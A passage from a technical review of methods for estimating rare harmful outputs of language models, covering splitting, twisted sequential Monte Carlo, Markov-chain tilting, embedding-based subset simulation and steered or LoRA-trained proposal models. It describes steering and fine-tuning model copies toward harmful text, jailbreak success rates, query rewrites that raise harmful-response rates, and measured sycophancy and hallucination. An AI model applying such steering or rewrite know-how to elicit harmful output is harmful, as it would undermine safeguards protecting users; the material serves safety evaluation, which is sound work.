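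At these probabilities, plain sampling would also have done well. With 1,024 samples, its relative error is 19%, 16% and 62% for the three requests, and averaging five runs reduces this to about 9%, 7% and 28%. Applying the gain formula to the reported standard deviations gives Weighted Ensemble gains of about 0.9, 0.6 and 5. Weighted Ensemble shows an advantage only for the rarest event, and five runs are too few to measure that advantage well. The results show that the method runs on a modern safety-trained model and that it beat two trained proposals at a small budget, but they provide little evidence about events of probability 10⁻⁶ or lower on such a model.

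### Changing the definition of the event

All the text in a Weighted Ensemble run comes from the original model, and the weights do not depend on which finished responses count as harmful. If the definition of harm changes, a tester can therefore judge the stored responses again and still get an unbiased estimate, provided nobody chose the new definition by looking at those responses.

Liu and colleagues tried this with a story prompt about a rhinoceros. They first ran each method with a toxicity threshold of 5, which has a reference probability of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. They then reused the same outputs to estimate the probability for a threshold of 3, where the reference is 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. Weighted Ensemble with final-layer representations gave 2.85 × 10⁻⁴. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ and activation steering gave 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, both about 60% too low.

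The trained proposals concentrate on the old event and rarely produce the responses that the new event adds. Suppose these added responses make up a fraction ρ of the new event's probability, and the proposal produces them with probability η. Liu and colleagues show that the relative variance per sample is then at least ρ²/η − 1. In the rhinoceros test ρ is about 0.85, so if η were one in 1,000, the relative variance would be at least 700.

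This was a fairly easy change for Weighted Ensemble, because the added responses scored just below the old threshold on the same scale, and the bins already steered sampling towards them. For an unrelated kind of harm, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the bins might be no better than random ones, which did worse than plain sampling in the first test.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

The bins in Weighted Ensemble only group texts with similar prospects. A more ambitious approach is to learn the committor itself. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a function called a twist that scores partial texts. The ideal twist is the expected value of the final target given the text so far, which for a yes-or-no event is the committor. Sequential Monte Carlo methods extend a set of weighted particles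 step by step and resample them along the way.

The twist ψ helps to choose which particles to copy, and it can also change how they continue. When a particle adds token u, drawn from a proposal Q, its weight for that step is

[P(u | text) ÷ Q(u | text)] × [ψ(text + u) ÷ ψ(text)]

The algorithm copies particles in proportion to these weights and estimates p as the product of each step's average weight. If Q is the original model, the first factor in each weight is 1, so a particle whose twist rises from 0.001 to 0.01 gets ten times as many copies, on average, as one whose twist stays the same.

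ψ is 1 at the start of a response, and at the end it is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. The twist ratios along any one response therefore cancel, leaving the ordinary importance-sampling weight. The estimate is unbiased for any positive twist fixed before the run, however inaccurate, as long as Q can produce every response that P can. If ψ is exactly the committor and Q is the ideal proposal, all the weights are equal and every run returns p.

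Resampling can fix the weight degeneracy that long outputs cause. In *Foresight*, Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compare lower bounds on the relative variance with and without resampling. Let κ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal to the one in use, summed over the whole path. Without resampling, the relative variance per particle is at least e^κ − 1, which is about 22,000 for κ = 10. If the path consists of ten blocks with equal shares of κ, and the algorithm resamples between them, the bound is 10(e − 1), or about 17. But resampling with an inaccurate twist adds variance, because the algorithm copies the wrong particles. In their experiments, resampling was necessary for a small molecule over 16,000 steps, but not for a simulated field that separates into two phases, where the learned proposal was accurate enough.

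### Learning a twist without examples

Zhao and colleagues train the twist with contrastive twist learning. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes this method as a positive–negative update. Each update raises the twist for the beginnings of responses that fit the target and lowers it for beginnings that the current twisted model tends to produce.

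Training a twist requires positive examples, which are hard to get when the event is rare. In the cabinet test, 10,240 training samples from the original model would contain 0.13 hits on average. A partly trained twist can find more hits, but it needs some examples to learn from first. For the illegal-goods request, 768 samples from the original model would contain about two hits, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo returned zero in every run. Yang and colleagues conclude that training a model to score partial texts is itself a difficult rare-event problem.

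Fan and colleagues avoid this problem for certain physical systems. They start simulations inside the rare event, let them relax back to ordinary states, and read the paths backwards. If the system is reversible, meaning that in equilibrium it is as likely to follow a path in one direction as in the other, the reversed paths are exact samples of how the event comes about. Text generation is not reversible, because a language model only adds tokens. With a graded score, a twist can instead learn from easier events first, as the cross-entropy method does. Liu and several of his co-authors have also proposed a multilevel version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo for language models.

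Other researchers have used sequential Monte Carlo to find good answers rather than to estimate probabilities. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2025) apply the twisted version to mathematical reasoning in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* keeps many partial solutions active in parallel and reports 80.6% correct answers on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Its runs were much more likely to fail when their weight collapsed onto a few particles. Positive examples are plentiful in mathematical reasoning because the models solve many of the problems anyway. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models* studies how accurate a twist has to be. It measures inaccuracy by the Bellman error, which is zero for the ideal twist. For the committor, zero error means that each text's value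 equals the average value one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities.

### Several unlikely steps or one very unlikely token

Splitting works well when an event develops gradually but can't help when a single improbable token decides it, as in the example of the email's first line. The variance formula for Weighted Ensemble quantifies this difference. For example, a tester might apply Weighted Ensemble, with a checkpoint every four tokens, to two events that each have probability 10⁻⁵ in a 20-token response.

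The first event develops gradually. In each of the five stretches between checkpoints, the text must take another turn towards harm, and a text that has taken all the earlier turns takes the next one with probability 1/10. Suppose the bins separate texts still on track from the rest, and each bin gets half the particles. All on-track texts have the same committor, so V is zero. The first stretch contributes 9p² to σ², and each of the other four contributes 18p² because only half the particles are on track. The total is 81p². With 14,336 particles, the relative error is about 7.5%, compared with 264% for plain sampling. The gain is more than 1,200.

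The best setup in the cabinet test had a relative error of about 160%, with the same number of particles and an event of nearly the same probability. Its bins may have been a poor substitute for the committor, or the toxic continuations may have appeared too suddenly for any bins to help, since a single word can be enough to make a short children's story toxic.

In the second event, everything depends on the last token. Whatever the model has written so far, it has a 10⁻⁵ chance of ending with the one token that completes the event. Until then, every text has the same committor, and the formula becomes

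σ² = p(1 − p) × Σ π²/α

where the sum is over the bins at the last checkpoint. It is never less than 1, so the best possible result is the same as plain sampling. With one bin for 99% of the probability and another for 1%, equal division gives 1.96, and the tester needs almost twice as many samples as with plain sampling. If the decisive token came first instead of last, splitting still wouldn't help, because the outcome would be settled before the first checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints make no difference either, since a token is the smallest step the model takes.

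Hidden representations can't predict the outcome of that draw, because the random number that picks the token is independent of everything the model has computed. But they could show that the decisive token has become more likely. Suppose 1% of texts give it a probability of one in 1,000 and the rest give it none, so that p is again 10⁻⁵. The two groups may be impossible to tell apart from their words alone. If the representations distinguish them, bins that separate the groups give a gain of about 48. Nearly all the remaining variance comes from the one-in-1,000 draw, which splitting can't make more likely.

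Twisted sequential Monte Carlo can make that draw more likely, because its proposal can raise the decisive token's probability and its weights correct for the change. But the twist would have to learn which token to favour, and in the second event the original model produces only one example per 100,000 responses. A tester who already knows the token and can read the model's probabilities needs neither method. They can sample a text up to the last token and record the probability that the decisive token comes next. In the second event, one such text gives exactly 10⁻⁵.

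## Markov chains over whole responses, and subset simulation on embeddings

A Markov chain over complete responses can change the opening of a response, which splitting would have to keep. However, a chain that edits one word at a time can get stuck at garbled intermediate texts. A group of physicists at the University of Nottingham avoids this by having the language model make the edits.

### Cut, rewrite, accept or reject

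*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts transition path sampling, a technique chemists use to study how molecules get from one stable state to another. Each step of the chain cuts the current response x at a random position and keeps the text before the cut. The original model then writes a new ending, which gives a candidate response y. The chain moves to y or stays at x, depending on their scores.

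The chain samples from an exponentially tilted distribution, proportional to P(x)e^(θs(x)), without computing the average over all continuations that tilting token by token would require. Suppose x and y have the same length, so that each cut is equally likely in both directions. The Metropolis–Hastings ratio is then

[P(new ending) e^(θs(y)) × P(old ending)] ÷ [P(old ending) e^(θs(x)) × P(new ending)]

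where both probabilities are conditional on the shared opening. They cancel, and the chain accepts y with probability

min{1, e^(θ(s(y) − s(x)))}

If the lengths differ, the exponential is also multiplied by the length of x divided by the length of y. A tester needs only the score and a way to resume the model from a partial response, not the model's token probabilities.

In a conference talk, Dorman and colleagues give an example that starts with "The sky is" and favours text that is harder to read. The current text continues "blue and cloudy. What day is it?" and has a readability score of −3.86. The candidate, "blue, radiant and dazzling", scores 2.26, so the chain accepts it with certainty. The next candidate ends in "cloudy" instead of "dazzling" and scores 0.91. The chain accepts it with probability 0.87, which implies that θ is about 0.1. With θ = 1, the probability would be 0.26.

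### Combining several tilts

Dorman and colleagues use such samples to estimate a probability under the original model. They draw samples under a series of increasingly strong tilts and combine them with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), which Shirts and Chodera published in 2008.

The tester can compare tilts through the scores they share. Suppose 1% of plain samples have a score of 5, compared with 30% of samples at θ = 1. Tilting has made this score 30 times more frequent. In theory the factor is e⁵/M(1), where M(θ) is the average of e^(θs(x)) under the original model, so M(1) is about 4.9. If 1% of the tilted samples have a score of 9, the original probability of that score is 0.01 × 4.9/e⁹, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶. A few thousand plain samples would probably contain no responses with that score. The tester can then link a stronger tilt to this one in the same way.

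MBAR makes all these comparisons at once. If there are Nⱼ samples from each tilt θⱼ, it pools them and solves

M(θᵢ) = Σ e^(θᵢs(x)) ÷ D(x), with D(x) = Σ Nⱼ e^(θⱼs(x)) ÷ M(θⱼ)

The first sum is over the pooled samples and the second is over the tilts. The unknown values of M appear on both sides, so a program adjusts them until they are consistent, keeping M(0) at 1. The estimate of p is the sum of 1/D(x) over all the hits in the pool. This works only if neighbouring tilts produce some of the same scores, and Dorman and colleagues use a minimum overlap of 3%.

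### Hard-to-read and improbable stories

The main test used TinyStories-8M, a smaller relative of the story model in the Weighted Ensemble experiments. The prompt introduced a rhinoceros in a big forest, and the model continued it for 100 tokens at temperature 1. The two scores were the continuation's log-probability and its automated readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences. An index of 1 suits a child of five or six, and 14 suits a university student. A high index is a harmless stand-in for unwanted behaviour in a model of children's stories.

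For each score, Dorman and colleagues used ten tilts towards high values and ten towards low values, and ran 400,000 steps at each tilt. Each step rewrote about 50 tokens on average, so the chains generated about 400 million tokens per score. The comparison runs generated about the same number of tokens in 4.2 million plain samples.

Plain sampling found few or no stories in the tails. For readability, it hardly went beyond the range of the training data. The combined samples covered the tails well beyond that range. They estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could reach, with much narrower error bars relative to the estimates. Shorter runs on four other prompts also reached further into the tails than plain sampling in nearly every case.

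The talk reports a 10⁸-fold improvement over plain sampling. Yang and colleagues point out that no independent reference probabilities exist that far into the tails, so the figure depends on how well the chains explored each tilted distribution. Dorman and colleagues calculated 96% confidence intervals by resampling whole chains, which measures only how much the chains differ from one another. They also compared the full runs with runs half as long. In parts of the tails, the estimate changed by nearly 100%, so they conclude that their results there are probably of the right order of magnitude.

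Many of the least readable stories the chains found consist largely of a syllable repeated dozens of times, which the index treats as one very long word. The model gives such text a fairly high probability, because after enough repetitions another one is likely. Strongly tilted chains often got stuck on these stories, rejecting nearly every new ending because almost any change would lower the score. Capping the index at 15 helped, and the researchers discarded tilts at which parallel chains disagreed too much.

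The 400,000 steps in each chain had to run one after another, and together they generated about 20 million tokens. A large model that generates 100 tokens a second would need more than two days to run one such chain, and using more processors to run other chains in parallel would not shorten that time.

### Why the chain misses isolated regions

Yang and colleagues later tested the method on events with known probabilities. Each event was the appearance of a particular token anywhere in a ten-token output from GPT-2 Small. They obtained precise reference probabilities by adding up the probability the model gives the token at each position, over about a million ordinary outputs. The score was the average log-probability of the target token over the ten positions. They ran ten chains with tilts from 0.1 to 1.0 and evaluated 128,000 outputs per event.

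| Target token | Reference probability | Hits expected in 128,000 plain samples | Share of hits with the chains | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The sampler recorded no hits for the three events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues trained a separate proposal for each event. With slightly less computation than the sampler, these proposals gave estimates within about 36% of the reference for all five events.

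Part of the explanation is that tilting made the events only slightly more common, by a factor of 1.7 for the first token and 5.8 for the second. The score is an average over ten positions, so making the target token 22,000 times more likely at one position raises it by only 1. Even the strongest tilt favours the text by a factor of only 2.7 for that increase, and the original model must still draw the token. Yang and colleagues did not tune the tilts to each event. Stronger tilts might have done better, although a rule of thumb from Dorman and colleagues would have given even weaker ones for scores of this size. The experiment shows that the sampler can fail even with a relevant score and a reasonable-looking schedule, but it doesn't establish 10⁻⁵ as a general limit.

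Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to local rewriting, which makes isolated groups of outputs hard to reach. For the phishing request, suppose one response in 100,000 opens with the email's first line, the rest are refusals, and each has 100 tokens. To get from a refusal to the email, the chain has to cut at the beginning, which happens once in 100 steps, and the model then has to produce the rare opening. This takes ten million steps on average and generates as many tokens as five million complete responses. Plain sampling would find the opening in about 100,000 responses.

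As with splitting, a graded score helps only if some texts lie between the refusal and the email. Moving away from a harmful response is just as difficult, because a chain that has reached one kind must discard nearly all of it to reach another with a different beginning. In the version of the algorithm that Dorman and colleagues give in an appendix, the cut always keeps the first token, so a chain can never change it. That hardly matters for their prompt, which ends partway through the word "rhinoceros", but the first token of a reply to the phishing request may determine whether the model refuses.

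The usual checks may not reveal a missed region. Both groups used the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. If ten chains have all produced only refusals, their samples will be similar, and the statistic can indicate convergence even though every chain has missed the same region.

Dorman and colleagues suggest several improvements that they did not test. Chains at different tilts could exchange texts, which would free chains that are stuck. A model that can fill in missing text could rewrite the opening and keep the rest, and a model trained to favour high scores could write better candidates. If a different model writes the candidates, the probabilities no longer cancel, so the tester needs the original model's token probabilities.

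They also warn against tilting by a yes-or-no judgement, which guides a chain as poorly as it guides splitting. For unsafe text, they suggest using a graded score instead, such as a count of suspicious words.

### Learning a score from labelled examples

Wang and colleagues try to learn the score instead. Their method, SCARCE, keeps the levels and Markov chains of subset simulation but computes the score from an embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an output. The tester collects labelled examples of failures and normal outputs, embeds them, and picks a geometric measure of how close a new output is to the failures. One measure is the position along the line from the average normal example to the average failure. Another is the distance to the centre of the failures, adjusted for how widely the failures spread in each direction.

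A high score doesn't guarantee that the judge will count an output as a failure. SCARCE therefore estimates the probability of a surrogate event A, that the score exceeds some threshold, and corrects it to get the probability of the true event T. Precision is the share of outputs in A that are true failures, and recall is the share of true failures that fall in A. Both P(A) × precision and P(T) × recall equal the probability that an output belongs to both events, so

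P(T) = P(A) × precision ÷ recall

If A has probability 10⁻⁴, half of its outputs are true failures, and A contains three quarters of all true failures, then P(T) is 6.7 × 10⁻⁵.

The formula is exact only if precision and recall describe the population being studied. Precision is especially sensitive to the choice of population when failures are rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 is hostile, and the tester measured precision on hostile requests alone. If a harmless request is one thousandth as likely as a hostile one to cross the threshold, harmless requests roughly double the estimate.

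### The comparison on handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues first applied SCARCE to MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The event was a change in the classifier's answer when an image is randomly altered. They estimated a reference probability for each of 100 test images from a million random alterations, and these probabilities averaged 4.0 × 10⁻³. The five best scores gave averages very close to this, with mean absolute errors of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Classical subset simulation averaged 9.6 × 10⁻³, and its mean absolute error of 5.7 × 10⁻³ was 400 to 500 times larger.

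This ratio reflects the classical baseline's poor accuracy more than SCARCE's performance. The baseline used about 447,000 evaluations per image, and plain sampling with the same number would have had a mean absolute error below 10⁻⁴, at least 60 times smaller than the baseline's. Wang and colleagues attribute the baseline's error to a badly placed threshold. SCARCE used between 661,000 and 715,000 evaluations, only about a third fewer than the million used for the reference. An event with a probability of four in 1,000 doesn't need a rare-event method, and the test doesn't show how the learned scores would perform at a probability of 10⁻⁶.

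### A known success rate times an assumed share

The second application concerns jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B. The data come from 2,016 requests, each with 20 turns of conversation, and the 988 harmful requests serve as the adversarial prompts. The judge is Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and a response counts as a jailbreak if the judge gives "unsafe" a probability above 0.80. Wang and colleagues also take the embeddings from the judge's last layer, so the score uses the same internal information as the label it predicts.

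The reference probability is the assumed share η of users who send adversarial prompts, multiplied by the fraction of adversarial conversations that succeed at a given turn, which ranges from 5% to 25%. This assumes that everyone else contributes practically no jailbreaks. With a success rate of 10% and one hostile user in 1,000, for example, the reference probability is 10⁻⁴.

The best score was the position of the embedding along the direction in which the embeddings vary most. Its relative error averaged 2.6% over five turns and values of η from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹. The references have an average uncertainty of ±27.9%. If these are 95% intervals, even a perfect estimate would differ from independent references by about 11% on average. The much closer agreement suggests that the estimates and references share sampling errors, probably because the correction relies on labelled examples from the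 same data.

The rarity in this test comes from η, which the researchers chose. Successes themselves are not rare, and a tester could measure their rate to within 10% by counting them in 300 to 1,900 adversarial conversations, then multiply that rate by any η. The test shows that SCARCE can recover this product from a constructed population of embeddings when labelled successes are available for the correction. It does not show that the method can find a kind of failure that nobody has seen, or that a Markov chain can reach such a failure by rewriting text.

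A second set of adversarial prompts more closely resembles an unfamiliar failure. The score and its threshold still worked, but with the old correction the estimate was 42% too low for η = 10⁻³. After Wang and colleagues recalculated precision and recall with labelled successes from the new set, the error fell to 2.93%. At η = 10⁻⁴ and 20,000 samples per level, the estimate was 45% too high even with the new correction. With 200,000 samples and three times as many rounds, it was 7% too high. An error of 42% would be acceptable for many rare-event estimates, but without labelled successes a tester can't tell whether the error is 42% or far larger.

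Choosing the score is also risky. The one with the smallest error on MNIST had a mean relative error of about 4,000% on the jailbreak data. For the adjusted distance, increasing the number of samples from 20,000 to 500,000 left the estimates about 30% too low. Wang and colleagues propose choosing scores by how rarely normal examples look like failures, using a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its ranking agreed fairly well with the actual errors, but they had only six families of scores to compare, and calculating the divergence again requires labelled failures. (They also prove a one-sided probability bound, which limits how often the estimate is far too high.)

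### Moving through prompts instead of responses

Some events have a natural score, so estimating their probability requires no labelled failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies extremely long or repetitive responses and uses length or repetition as the score. It estimates the probability that a random prompt produces such a response under greedy decoding. Independent Gaussian numbers determine a point in a separate model's embedding space for each position in the prompt, and the token nearest that point fills the position. The model under test only has to answer the resulting prompts. Because the Gaussian numbers are independent, Au and Beck's original Markov chain step applies without change.

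Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. Estimates from so few evaluations are imprecise. For example, with two levels of 100 samples, where each sample has a 10% chance of passing, the estimate of a 10⁻² probability has a relative error of about 67% if the chains are well tuned. The results also varied substantially with the model that supplied the token embeddings, because that model determines which prompts are likely. They therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same artificial distribution of prompts, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

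## Learned proposals for harmful responses

Splitting doesn't help when the event depends on one very unlikely token. Importance sampling can make that token common, but the proposal must change many next-token distributions in a coordinated way. Researchers have tried using an altered copy of the model under test as the proposal.

### A language model as the proposal

When the proposal is a language model, the importance weights are easy to compute. The proposal computes its token probabilities as it writes a response, and a single pass of the finished text through the original model gives that model's probabilities for the same tokens. Yang and colleagues found that a weighted sample took 10% to 14% longer than a plain one.

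A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so an altered copy used as the proposal can normally produce every harmful response in the event, as an unbiased estimate requires. It may be unable to if the program discards the proposal's least probable tokens during sampling, as is common in ordinary use.

An altered copy of the model takes context into account, unlike a table of token probabilities. Changing the network's parameters affects its predictions after every possible beginning, and the text usually stays grammatical. The potential gain is large. In the toxic-story tests of *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, the original model generally produced no story above the toxicity threshold, but a proposal guided by a learned twist gave tight upper and lower bounds on the probability of such a story, with or without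 resampling.

### Frequent hits and even weights

A proposal that makes the event common can still give poor estimates. Let r be the fraction of the proposal's responses that are hits, and let χ² be the variance of the importance weights among those hits, divided by the square of their mean. Yang and colleagues show that the relative variance per sample is

(1 − r)/r + χ²/r

They call the first term event scarcity and the second weight dispersion. If half the responses are hits and all hits have the same weight, the two terms sum to 1, and 100 samples give a relative error of 10%. If the hit rate stays the same but χ² is 99, the sum is 199, and the same precision takes 19,900 samples. Raising the hit rate to 100% would only about halve the number of samples needed.

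χ² is zero only if the proposal preserves the relative probabilities of the hits. In the phishing example, a good proposal would produce the email far more often but keep the nine-to-one mix of direct openings and fraud warnings.

The cabinet-story test by Liu and colleagues shows how much the second term, weight dispersion, can matter. With activation steering, the method described next, 45% of the samples were hits, so event scarcity contributed only about 1.2 to the relative variance. The spread of the estimates between runs implies a total relative variance of roughly 37,000, nearly all of it from weight dispersion. The average effective sample size of 747 would suggest a relative error of about 4%, but the actual error was about 300%.

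### Shifting the original model's activations

Angell and colleagues presented a method that uses a steered model as the proposal at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. As a language model computes the next token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Steering shifts these activations along a direction associated with some behaviour, which the researchers find by comparing activations on contrasting examples. A stronger shift makes harmful responses more frequent but also moves the proposal further from the original model, so the importance weights become less even.

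Two other settings limit the weights. The proposal can be a mixture that takes a share α of each next-token distribution from the original model. Every token then has at least α times its original probability, so no single token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α. The program can also switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens, so that every later token contributes a factor of exactly 1. With α = 1/2 and a switch after ten tokens, for example, no response can have a weight above 2¹⁰, or 1,024, however long it is. Switching early should work well when the opening of a response largely determines whether the model complies.

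Angell and colleagues choose the three settings with the cross-entropy criterion. They draw responses under many random combinations of settings, then pick the combination that gives the highest probability to the harmful responses, counting each in proportion to its weight. Comparing combinations takes no new samples. For the harmful queries, they chose the settings using a tenth of the queries and used the resulting proposal for all of them.

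### How well activation steering works

Angell and colleagues ran their main test on the 313 StrongREJECT queries, using five models from their plain-sampling experiment, the largest of which was Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. A small language model trained to grade harmful responses scored each response from 0 to 1, and a response counted as harmful if it scored at least 0.75. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per query generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. They put the overall saving at a factor of 10 to 20 and report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability on the order of 10⁻⁴.

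They also tested two kinds of misbehaviour in response to harmless questions: sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (made-up facts). For each behaviour, they used 20 leading questions and two models, and a larger language model judged the responses. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

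These results support the method down to probabilities of roughly 10⁻⁴ but provide almost no information about smaller ones, because the reference probabilities are estimated from only 10,000 plain samples. An event with probability 10⁻⁴ occurs on average once in that many samples, so its reference has a relative error of about 100%. The comparison also leaves out queries with a reference of zero. At a probability of 10⁻⁵, this removes about nine queries in ten, and the reference for the rest is at least ten times too high.

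Some published estimates are much smaller. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². With at most 1,000 samples, the weights of all the hits must have added up to no more than 5 × 10⁻⁹. It's impossible to tell from the samples whether Phi-4 almost never answers this question harmfully or the steered copy found only kinds of harmful answer that Phi-4 would hardly ever write.

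High estimates are easier to check. For each of 100 queries, Angell and colleagues found the rewrite with the highest estimate, then drew 100 plain samples for the original and 100 for the rewrite. For Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original queries gave at least one harmful response, compared with 61% of the rewrites. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. The method can therefore identify dangerous wordings even if its smallest estimates are unreliable.

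They also used estimates for 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to predict the highest probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, nearly every original question probably had rewrites in both groups, so this is little evidence that the predictions would be as close for entirely new questions.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoid unreliable weights by computing a lower bound on p instead of an unbiased estimate. They also steer a model towards harmful text, but only to search for harmful beginnings of responses. They then add up the exact probabilities of the beginnings they find under the original model. The sum is a lower bound on p however poor the search is, provided that a response that becomes harmful stays harmful whatever follows. The bound does not show how much probability the search missed.

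Activation steering needs examples of the behaviour to find the direction and sampled harmful responses to choose the settings. If the random combinations of settings produce no harmful response, the cross-entropy criterion is zero for every combination and cannot rank them. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for a way to train a proposal without any examples of the event.

### Training a proposal without examples

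Their method, Iterative Unalignment, changes the model's parameters instead of its activations. It trains a small set of additional parameters, known as a LoRA adapter, and leaves the original ones as they are. The training signal is a substitute objective S, which need not define the event but should tend to rise as the event becomes more likely. In each of 300 steps, the current proposal writes 128 texts, and the program adjusts the adapter to increase the average of

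S(x) − λR(x)

where R penalises departures from the original model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the program draws fresh samples from the finished proposal, applies the real yes-or-no definition of the event, and computes the usual weighted estimate.

Most of the tests use single-token events like those in the Markov-chain comparison. For these, S is the average log-probability of the target token, as in that comparison, but computed under the proposal. The proposal gives the target some probability at every position even if it never generates the token. Raising that probability tenfold adds 2.3 to its logarithm, whether it starts at 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻³. Training can therefore improve S long before the first hit.

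A substitute objective that favours texts outside the event only wastes samples, because the final judgement sets their contribution to zero. Leaving out part of the event is much more harmful, because most estimates will then be too low. In the phishing example, a substitute that rewarded only the email's usual first line would make the proposal neglect the fraud warnings, and most estimates would be about 10% too low. If it rewarded only fraud warnings, the proposal would neglect the direct openings, and most estimates would be a tenth of the true value.

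### The divergence penalty

Without a penalty, training tends to concentrate on whichever version of the event is easiest to produce. Ideally, the penalty would be χ² itself. But the largest contributions to χ² come from hits that the proposal rarely writes, and a batch of 128 texts will usually contain none of them. Yang and colleagues use a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model to the proposal instead:

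R(x) = Σ Σ Q(u | text) ln[Q(u | text)/P(u | text)]

The inner sum is over every token u in the vocabulary, and the outer sum over the positions in the text. This divergence weights texts more heavily when the proposal generates them often, so a batch estimates it fairly well. For the same reason, a group of hits that the proposal has stopped generating barely affects it. The substitute objective has to keep such a group from disappearing.

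The penalty also acts against making the event more common. Raising an event from a probability of 10⁻⁸ to a hit rate of 30% requires a divergence of at least 4.9, even if the proposal preserves the relative probabilities of all the hits. The event stays rare if λ is too large, but if λ is too small, the proposal collapses onto a few versions of the event and most estimates are too low. Yang and colleagues observed both failures with fixed values of λ.

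They therefore adjust λ during training according to the ratio of the effective sample size to the number of samples. They compute this ratio from the weights of the whole batch until 10% of a batch are hits, and from the weights of the hits alone after that. They increase λ if the ratio falls below a target and decrease it if the ratio rises above the target.

With the published settings, this control is rather loose. The first target is 0.005, but the ratio for a batch of 128 cannot be below 1/128, or 0.0078, so λ can only fall during the first phase. In the second phase, where the target is 0.1, λ can rise by at most 0.1% per step. The ratio also has the usual weakness of effective sample size, since it reflects only the observed weights.

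### Results on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events. Of these, 246 were the appearance of a single token, 63 were texts that a simple profanity classifier scored above some threshold, and ten required three tokens to appear together. The models were GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a Google model with about 2.6 billion parameters. The rarest event had a probability of about 10⁻⁹. The reference probabilities for the single-token events had relative errors of about 1%, even for the rarest.

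Their usual criterion is that 95% of repeated estimates must fall within a factor of ten of the reference. Plain sampling meets it with about 3/p samples, which give a 95% chance of at least one hit. The table gives geometric means for GPT-2 Small over ten single-token events at each length, with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The times are for a single A100 GPU and include training the proposal.

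| Tokens generated | Samples, learned proposal | Samples, plain | Time, learned proposal | Time, plain | Gain in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 349 | 8.7 × 10⁷ | 4 minutes | 4.7 days | 1,750 |
| 30 | 255 | 7.7 × 10⁷ | 11 minutes | 12 days | 1,660 |
| 50 | 1,103 | 9.24 × 10⁷ | 37 minutes | 25 days | 949 |

The method still needed over 800 times less compute than plain sampling under stricter criteria, down to an error of about a factor of three. Yang and colleagues did not test stricter criteria than that because checking plain sampling at higher precision would have taken too much computation. The results therefore show that the method can find the order of magnitude of a very small probability, but not that it can estimate one to within 10%.

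The average was 1,103 samples, but the number varied widely between events. Training on 50-token texts takes about 18 minutes, and drawing 1,103 samples takes half a minute. The average time was 37 minutes, so at least one of the ten events must have required more than 45,000 samples.

With 128 samples after training, 95% of the estimates for GPT-2 Small events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of 15 of the reference. Most of this error probably comes from uneven weights. In five single-token examples, between 17% and 62% of the proposal's samples were hits, so 128 samples would have given relative errors of only 7% to 20% if all the hits had equal weights.

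Yang and colleagues tested Gemma-2 only with ten-token texts. Events in the same range took an average of 1,445 samples, about four times as many as on GPT-2 Small. Plain sampling would have taken 1.35 × 10⁸. They suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary of 256,000 tokens may make the weights harder to control.

### When training costs more than it saves

Training a proposal takes as much computing time as drawing about 46,000 plain samples from GPT-2 Small, or 54,000 from Gemma-2. Under the factor-of-ten criterion, plain sampling therefore takes less computing time for events with probabilities above about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

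One three-token event required a text to contain "the", "was" and "and" in any order, which has a probability of 0.7%. The learned proposal needed 256 samples and plain sampling needed 455, but the learned proposal used about 146 times as much computation once training is counted. For "the", "was" and "connect" in any order, which has a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, the learned proposal needed 4,096 samples instead of about 805,000 and reduced computation by a factor of 11.3. This was the largest reduction among the five events without a fixed order. When the tokens had to appear in a fixed order, the largest reduction was by a factor of 35.3, for an event with a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶.

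These gains are much smaller than those in the table, mainly because the events are more common. Even a perfect proposal would have achieved gains of only about 12 and 36 with the same amount of training. The events without a fixed token order were also harder, because the proposal had to cover every possible order.

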